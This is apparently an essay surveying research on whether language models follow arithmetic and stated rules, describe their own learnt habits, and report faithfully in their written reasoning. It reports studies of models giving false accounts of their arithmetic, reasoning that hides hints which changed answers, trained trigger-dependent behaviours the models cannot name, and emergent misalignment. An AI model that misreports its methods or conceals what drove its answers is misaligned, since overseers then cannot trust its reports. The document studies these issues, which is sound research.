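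Barman and colleagues also examined the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B just before it answered. After the model's ordinary training, they could read the last digits of the two numbers being added with 87 and 98 per cent accuracy, but the last digit of the sum with only 12.7 per cent accuracy, little better than guessing. That may be because the model writes the answer from left to right and doesn't need the last digit yet. Training with the value code raised accuracy for the sum's last digit to 84.8 per cent, but even with this information the model failed on longer numbers. Being able to read a digit from the internal state also doesn't show that the model uses it.

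A sum can be made unfamiliar by changing its symbols as well as its length. Yang Yan and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models which got between 74 and nearly 100 per cent of ordinary additions right fell to 7.5 per cent or less when arbitrary symbols replaced the digits. The rule was the same, but the models' skill depended on the familiar numerals. A person would also be slow and clumsy with new symbols at first, but she could look up the digit each one stood for and add as usual.

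It is simpler to say that "add" predicts these models' behaviour up to 15 or 20 digits, and not beyond, than to say that they follow a version of quus. The quus-adder in Kripke's story always answers 5 for large numbers, while these models give a variety of wrong answers. Results like McLeish's wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, since a model that adds 100-digit numbers has still given only finitely many answers. Barman and colleagues make this point against ordinary benchmarks, and propose to test instead whether models can form general functions and apply a procedure repeatedly. But any such test also consists of finitely many questions, so it may be a better test of ordinary competence without bringing us closer to answering the sceptic.

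The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* discusses OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2 per cent of products right when one number had six digits and the other eight. A nine-year-old who could do the four-digit problems would pass her exam without being tested on the longer ones. The post concludes that scores are poor evidence of whether a person or a model has mastered a rule, and that an account of the mechanism would be better evidence.

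### Whether researchers read the rule into the network

One can object that researchers partly read mechanisms of this kind into the network, as when someone who knows trigonometry sees it in a network's waves. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they defined their types of heuristic by patterns people can recognise. Hahn and Chater's warning against inferring an inner rule from a regularity applies here too.

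*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests this worry on networks small enough for a computer to go through the possible explanations one by one. Several different sets of parts in these networks could each reproduce the behaviour without error, and each set could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also got perfect scores on a strict causal test of the same network. In this test, a researcher matches each step of an algorithm with an internal state of the network, swaps that state for one from another input, and checks that the output changes exactly as the algorithm implies.

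This is strong evidence that passing such a test doesn't make an explanation the only correct one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats a causal match between algorithm and network as necessary for a valid interpretation, and looks for what else is required. It also criticizes the test for being all-or-nothing when many explanations, including the bag of heuristics, cover only part of what a network does.

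But the objection is weaker because researchers can't find their favourite rule in every network they look at. Zhong and colleagues gave up the Clock, until then the accepted account of modular addition, for one of their networks because its predictions were wrong. They also found no circles in about two-thirds of their one-layer networks and roughly nine out of ten of the deeper ones, although all had learnt the task. They left most of the networks without circles unexplained.

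Two explanations of a network that both fit the evidence so far may be compatible. "It combines several partial demands" and "it adds angles on five circles" can both be true, just as "she drove to work" and "she took the ring road" can. If the explanations are rivals, they should predict different effects for some alteration to the network that nobody has tried yet, and someone can try it. Quine's question applies in full only if their predictions match for every possible alteration, and then it is fair to ask what the disagreement is about.

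Even a unique mechanism wouldn't show that the network follows a rule in every sense. The network that adds modulo 113 easily meets Evans's condition, because each number has one position on each circle, and that position helps produce the answer to every sum containing the number. It doesn't meet Hahn and Chater's, since nothing in it states the formula for the cosine of a sum, any more than a slide rule states the laws of logarithms. Hahn and Chater also said that treating a network's connection strengths as statements of rules had never led anyone to a further generalisation about it. Describing the connections as a way of adding angles did lead to some. Nanda and colleagues used that description to identify which parts of the network they could remove without harm, and to detect the method thousands of passes before the network's answers to new sums showed any sign of it.

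## Whether language models can state the rules they act on and act on the rules they are given

People can ask a language model how it adds, which they can't do with the network that adds modulo 113, and they can also give it a rule in words and tell it to act on that rule. The tests of recognition and prior formulation therefore apply to language models in a way they don't apply to the braking program or the doubling program. Each test needs its own evidence, because a model might correctly describe a habit it picked up from examples and still ignore a rule in its instructions, or it might obey its instructions and give a false account of how it adds.

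### Describing a habit learnt from examples

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models short strings of words, each labelled true or false by a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The model had to label a new string and, in a separate trial, write down the rule. On the three kinds of rule each model applied best, the largest GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 72 per cent of the time.

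GPT-4 had the labelled strings in its prompt when it stated the rule, so it may have worked the rule out from them, as any reader could. Sherburn and colleagues also trained GPT-3 until it labelled at least 90 per cent of strings correctly under ten of the rules, even when the strings were misleading (with "parisian" in place of "paris", for example). Like Reber's subjects, this model could sort the strings but could not state the rule, and none of its 200 answers was right. When it was given the correct rule and a wrong one to choose between, it beat chance for only about half of the ten rules.

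In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues put the examples in the training data rather than in the prompt. They trained some models on choices such as one between a guaranteed sum and an even chance of a larger one, with the gamble always given as the answer. The training data contained no description of this behaviour as risky. They trained other models to write code with security flaws, or to play a game in which the model had to get the user to say a certain word without saying it itself. In a new conversation, the models trained on gambles described themselves as risk-taking. Models trained on the cautious choices described themselves as cautious, so training on choices doesn't by itself make a model claim to be bold.

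Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave a certain way only when a trigger was present. These models could sometimes tell that their behaviour depended on something, but they couldn't name the trigger when asked directly. For a rule of the form "in circumstances C, do A", they could report A but not C.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three main experiments on smaller, openly available models. They asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and requested one-word answers. They counted 100 per cent of the answers about risk as correct self-descriptions, 82 per cent of those about code, and about 70 per cent of those about the secret word.

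They got much the same answers by leaving the original model unchanged and adding one fixed list of numbers to its internal state. This suggests that training may simply push the model's state towards risk, and that this push may affect both the option it picks and the word it outputs when asked about risk. The report would then depend on the same thing as the behaviour, which in one way is what we want. But the push might also make the model describe everyone else as risk-seeking, so a good experiment would also include questions about other people.

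In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to plan dishes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The model left out all five in 4 per cent of dishes before training and in about 90 per cent afterwards. He also asked it to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. It named an average of 0.48 of the five before training, and 0.16 or 0.07 afterwards, depending on the training method.

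The trained model also became worse at saying what a professional chef would use. The share of its answers that included at least one of the five ingredients fell from 93 per cent to 36 or 14 per cent. So it seems to have learnt something closer to "don't write 'garlic'" than to "I cook without garlic", and stating the rule against writing the word would break it. The model in the word game also had to avoid its word, but the user said the word in the training conversations, which may be why that model could still pick it out.

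Agarwal also told the models that they had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which. The untrained model named at least one of the five forbidden ingredients in 65 per cent of its answers, so a correct answer is very weak evidence of recognition. Agarwal nevertheless concludes that the models are impaired only at listing the forbidden ingredients, because a model asked what it would personally use predicted its own recipes with 87.8 per cent accuracy. But that model left out garlic only 19 per cent of the time, so it doesn't seem to be one of those that had learnt the constraint.

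### Reporting the weight of each consideration

A general push is less likely to lead a model to the right answer when that answer is a number. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented a hundred characters, each of whom repeatedly chooses between two things of the same kind. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in five respects, including floor area and ceiling height. Each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each respect, and chooses the option with the higher weighted total.

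Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area, and two flats are otherwise alike. A flat that scores 0.9 for its ceilings and 0.5 for its area gets 80 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.5 = 57. One that scores 0.4 and 0.1 gets 29, so he takes the flat with the higher ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o on fifty choices by each character without showing it the weights. From its choices between new options, they estimated the weights it was using, which were close to the intended ones (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighted each feature when it chose as Macbeth. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights estimated from its choices, which accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation. Without the training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result.

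Plunkett and colleagues then trained the model on accurate reports for half the characters, and the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. The correlation also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71, for reports about choices the model had not been trained to make. The highest correlation they know of for people's reports of such weights is about 0.80.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, calls this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. The result still leaves doubt about what the model is reporting. A reader who remembered fifty of Macbeth's choices could estimate his weights without examining her own thinking, and the model may have learnt about Macbeth in much the same way. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the model introspects at all. Training it to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to report choosing that way.

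### A false account of a correct sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared a model's account of its arithmetic with its internal steps. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95 for 36 + 59, and it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced the answer, they found a rough estimate of the sum and separate work on the final digits, with no carrying.

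They attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learnt to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, in which people carry digits. It learnt to do sums through whatever parameter changes gave better answers, and nothing in this process required the explanation to match the method.

This example covers only one sum by one model. The account is partly right, since part of the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but it does not correctly state the rule the model followed. A person who had never seen inside the model would probably have believed it, because the answer was right and the method is sound.

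### What a model has ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model's internal state that the model can report. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated which change to the state would make the model more likely to output that word now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They could then read off which words a given state favoured, and swap one word for another inside the model to see the effect.

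One of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 resembles the case of the native speaker. They gave the model a passage that needed an adjective next. When they asked only for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the readings. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model was processing the same passage, and it answered correctly. Similarly, it got a verb's tense right, but the word "past" appeared only when they asked about time. So the model can use a grammatical category without having its name ready, and can produce the name when needed.

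In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's state. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages.

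The part of the state that determines the report is therefore different from whatever keeps the model writing Spanish. The report normally matches the behaviour, presumably because both draw on the same information, but the report can go wrong while the behaviour stays the same. Stich thought that speakers have no access to their stored grammar when they report on what they know. The separation is less complete in this model, because asking a question can make the information available for the report.

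These experiments don't quite show a model recognising its own rule, because the language of a passage and the part of speech it requires are facts about the text, which a reader could report without writing anything. To show recognition, an experiment would need the model to report on its own behaviour.

### Whether the report is about the model or about people

Language models learn from text in which people describe how they add, cook and choose, so one can object that a model's report merely repeats what people say about such tasks. The model's account of carrying digits is exactly what we would expect if that were true.

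One test of the objection is whether someone else could give the same report from the same evidence. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. A model can estimate its own temperature from text it has written, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a different model does equally well when it reads the same text. A model that estimates its temperature from its own text therefore doesn't have the *privileged access* that philosophers say a person has to her hunger, which she knows of in a way that others don't.

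In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model to predict the same features from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model made better predictions than the second. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But the first model might have silently worked out its answer and then described it, as a speaker can try out phrases in her head without knowing the rule she follows.

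*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the objection, from a much broader comparison covering nine kinds of behaviour. One was how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, measured separately for different school and university subjects. Each model was asked to predict its own rates. The predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what the models did when they were given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions.

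They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". These answers predicted the model's behaviour at 0.28, so asking about the model itself had added nothing. The average of other models' answers about themselves did better still, at 0.35. The models did differ from one another on several of the tests, so there were individual differences for self-reports to capture. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Asking about the model itself did change the answers on harmful behaviours, where models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general.

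*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a parallel result about grammar. Song and colleagues compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Asking a particular model about grammar is therefore no better a way to find out what it has learnt about English than asking another model.

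These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Betley and Plunkett unless the kind of tendency matters. Betley and Plunkett trained models to have unusual habits, whereas Blandfort and Pawar studied habits that models already had. Recent training may affect a model's choices and its self-description together. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) fits this suggestion, reporting that models described themselves as more harmful after training had made them harmful, and as less harmful after further training had improved their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also trained each model on its own records. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it used to behave.

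A defender of the models can reply that people's reports are open to the same doubt, since the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments gave much the same reasons as outsiders who had only heard a description. This is a fair reply to anyone who trusts people's explanations and dismisses a model's, but it doesn't make the account of carrying any truer. It is a reason to check both kinds of report, and Plunkett's random weights provide a check that works for both.

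With a model, researchers can also check whether a report depends on the state it describes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, does not come from reading earlier outputs, and comes from a representation of the state rather than directly from the state itself. Gurnee and colleagues' model met the dependence condition in one respect. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, and planted one, such as "lightning", while it processed the message. In most trials the model named the planted word, though naming a passing thought is much easier than stating the rule behind a habit.

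### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the parameters

A company that wants its chatbot to answer only in French can put "Answer only in French" at the start of every conversation. This adds the sentence to the model's input without changing the model's parameters. If someone deletes the sentence, the next conversation may be in English. The company can instead train the model on thousands of conversations in which the answers are in French. This changes the parameters, and the model then answers in French without an instruction in its input.

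The sentence in the prompt meets the first condition of the test of prior formulation, since it states the rule before the model answers. The French examples do not state the rule. Some training falls between the two. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the company then trains it on the revised answers. The principles helped produce the habit, but the finished model answers without reading them. It resembles the driver who learnt from the traffic code and practised until she no longer thought about it, and it can pass only the looser version of the test.

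The regresses of Sellars and Carroll also apply to language models, so a model can't rely on stated rules alone. To act on the instruction "Answer only in French", it needs a trained ability to respond to instructions.

The test also requires understanding, and words can affect a model much as the red letters affected the visitor at the swimming pool. Gurnee and colleagues told models to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. "Orange" and "lemon" appeared in readings of the models' internal state, though not in the copied text. When the models were told to ignore a topic, it appeared much less often, but still more often than when nobody had mentioned it. In some versions, just mentioning a topic worked almost as well as telling the models to think about it. So the models responded both to the difference between "think about" and "ignore"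 and to the mere mention of the topic.

### How reliably models obey

Models follow a single simple instruction most of the time, so researchers have made the task harder by adding more instructions. In July 2025 Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked twenty models to write a business report containing certain keywords. With 500 keywords, the best model included 68 per cent of them. The task tests the ability to keep track of a long list more than the understanding of rules, and a person who couldn't tick off the words while writing would probably do worse.

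Conflicting instructions are more revealing. If a developer tells a model to answer only in French and a user then asks for English, the model is usually meant to follow the developer's instruction. Zhihan Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with about 3,500 examples, some with conflicts and some without. Every model they tested did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best openly available model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly.

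Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures illustrate how models fail to follow instructions but don't measure the newest systems. A model that gives in to the user is still acting on a stated rule, but it fails to follow a rule about which instructions come first, which the prompt may never have stated. A new employee whose two managers disagree might make the same mistake without anyone doubting that she can follow instructions.

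A rule can also conflict with a habit from training. In base nine, where the digits go only up to 8, adding 25 and 36 gives 62, because 5 + 6 is one nine and two units. Someone who adds in base ten out of habit will say 61. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base ten, did much worse when the prompt specified another base. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the design is good because the words "in base nine" must have affected the answer if a model says 62, whereas a model might say 61 in base ten even if the prompt didn't name the base.

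### Changing the statement

A model's compliance with a stated rule is generally evidence that the rule caused the behaviour only if the model would have behaved differently without it. Suppose a shop's chatbot is instructed to "Accept returns within 30 days", and it accepts a return after 20 days. It may have used the instruction, or it may have used what it learnt from text about other shops, many of which allow 30 days.

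To find out, we can change 30 to 12 and nothing else. If the chatbot uses the instruction, it should now refuse the return after 20 days but still accept one after 10. Writing "a week and five days" instead of "12 days" should then make no difference. If its answers match whatever number we set, however we write it, then the meaning of the instruction explains what the chatbot does. The visitor at the swimming pool would fail a test like this, because she would still slow to a walk if we replaced the notice with one in the same red letters that told people to run.

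Such a test shows that the statement produced the behaviour through its content. It doesn't show that the rule was the model's reason in Boghossian's sense, which requires that the agent accept the rule. But it excludes cases in which the rule is present but a habit produces the behaviour, whereas checking only whether the model complied does not.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text becomes part of their input. A rule stated in the reasoning comes before the answer and may help produce it, like the silent resolution to eat nothing after nine and unlike the account of carrying, which came after the sum.

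The reasoning a model writes may still leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always A. Models then tended to answer A to a new question and wrote reasoning in favour of A that didn't mention the pattern. Across thirteen kinds of task, biases of this sort lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

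In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models built to reason in writing. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and selected the cases in which the hint led the model to switch to the suggested answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise summarises the later evidence as showing that models use planted hints but acknowledge them in only a minority of cases.

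This is good evidence that written reasoning is incomplete. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, it shows what models mention without being asked, and they might report more if asked. It also doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, since a hint may lead a model to write an argument for A, and the argument may then lead it to answer A.

We can test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by changing it, just as we changed the shop's instruction. Suppose a model has begun to add 36 and 59 in writing, and we alter its first line to "6 + 9 = 16, write 6 and carry 1". If the model relies on what it has written, it should answer 96. If it still answers 95, either it noticed the mistake or the written sum didn't affect its answer, and we have to read the rest of the reasoning to tell which. The model's account of carrying, which was false when given after the answer,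 could therefore be true when the model works out the sum in writing.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether their final answers changed. The answers often changed on some sets of questions and hardly ever on others. Researchers therefore need to test whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer for each kind of task. A model that needs its reasoning for a long calculation may not need it for an easy science question.

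Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They didn't train it to act on these principles, but it behaved better even in conversations that nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its internal state, and removing them eliminated most of the improvement. Training this model in what to say about its conduct therefore helped change its conduct, even when it didn't state the principles. However, the words aren't a full statement of any principle, and a general leaning towards honesty might have had the same effect.
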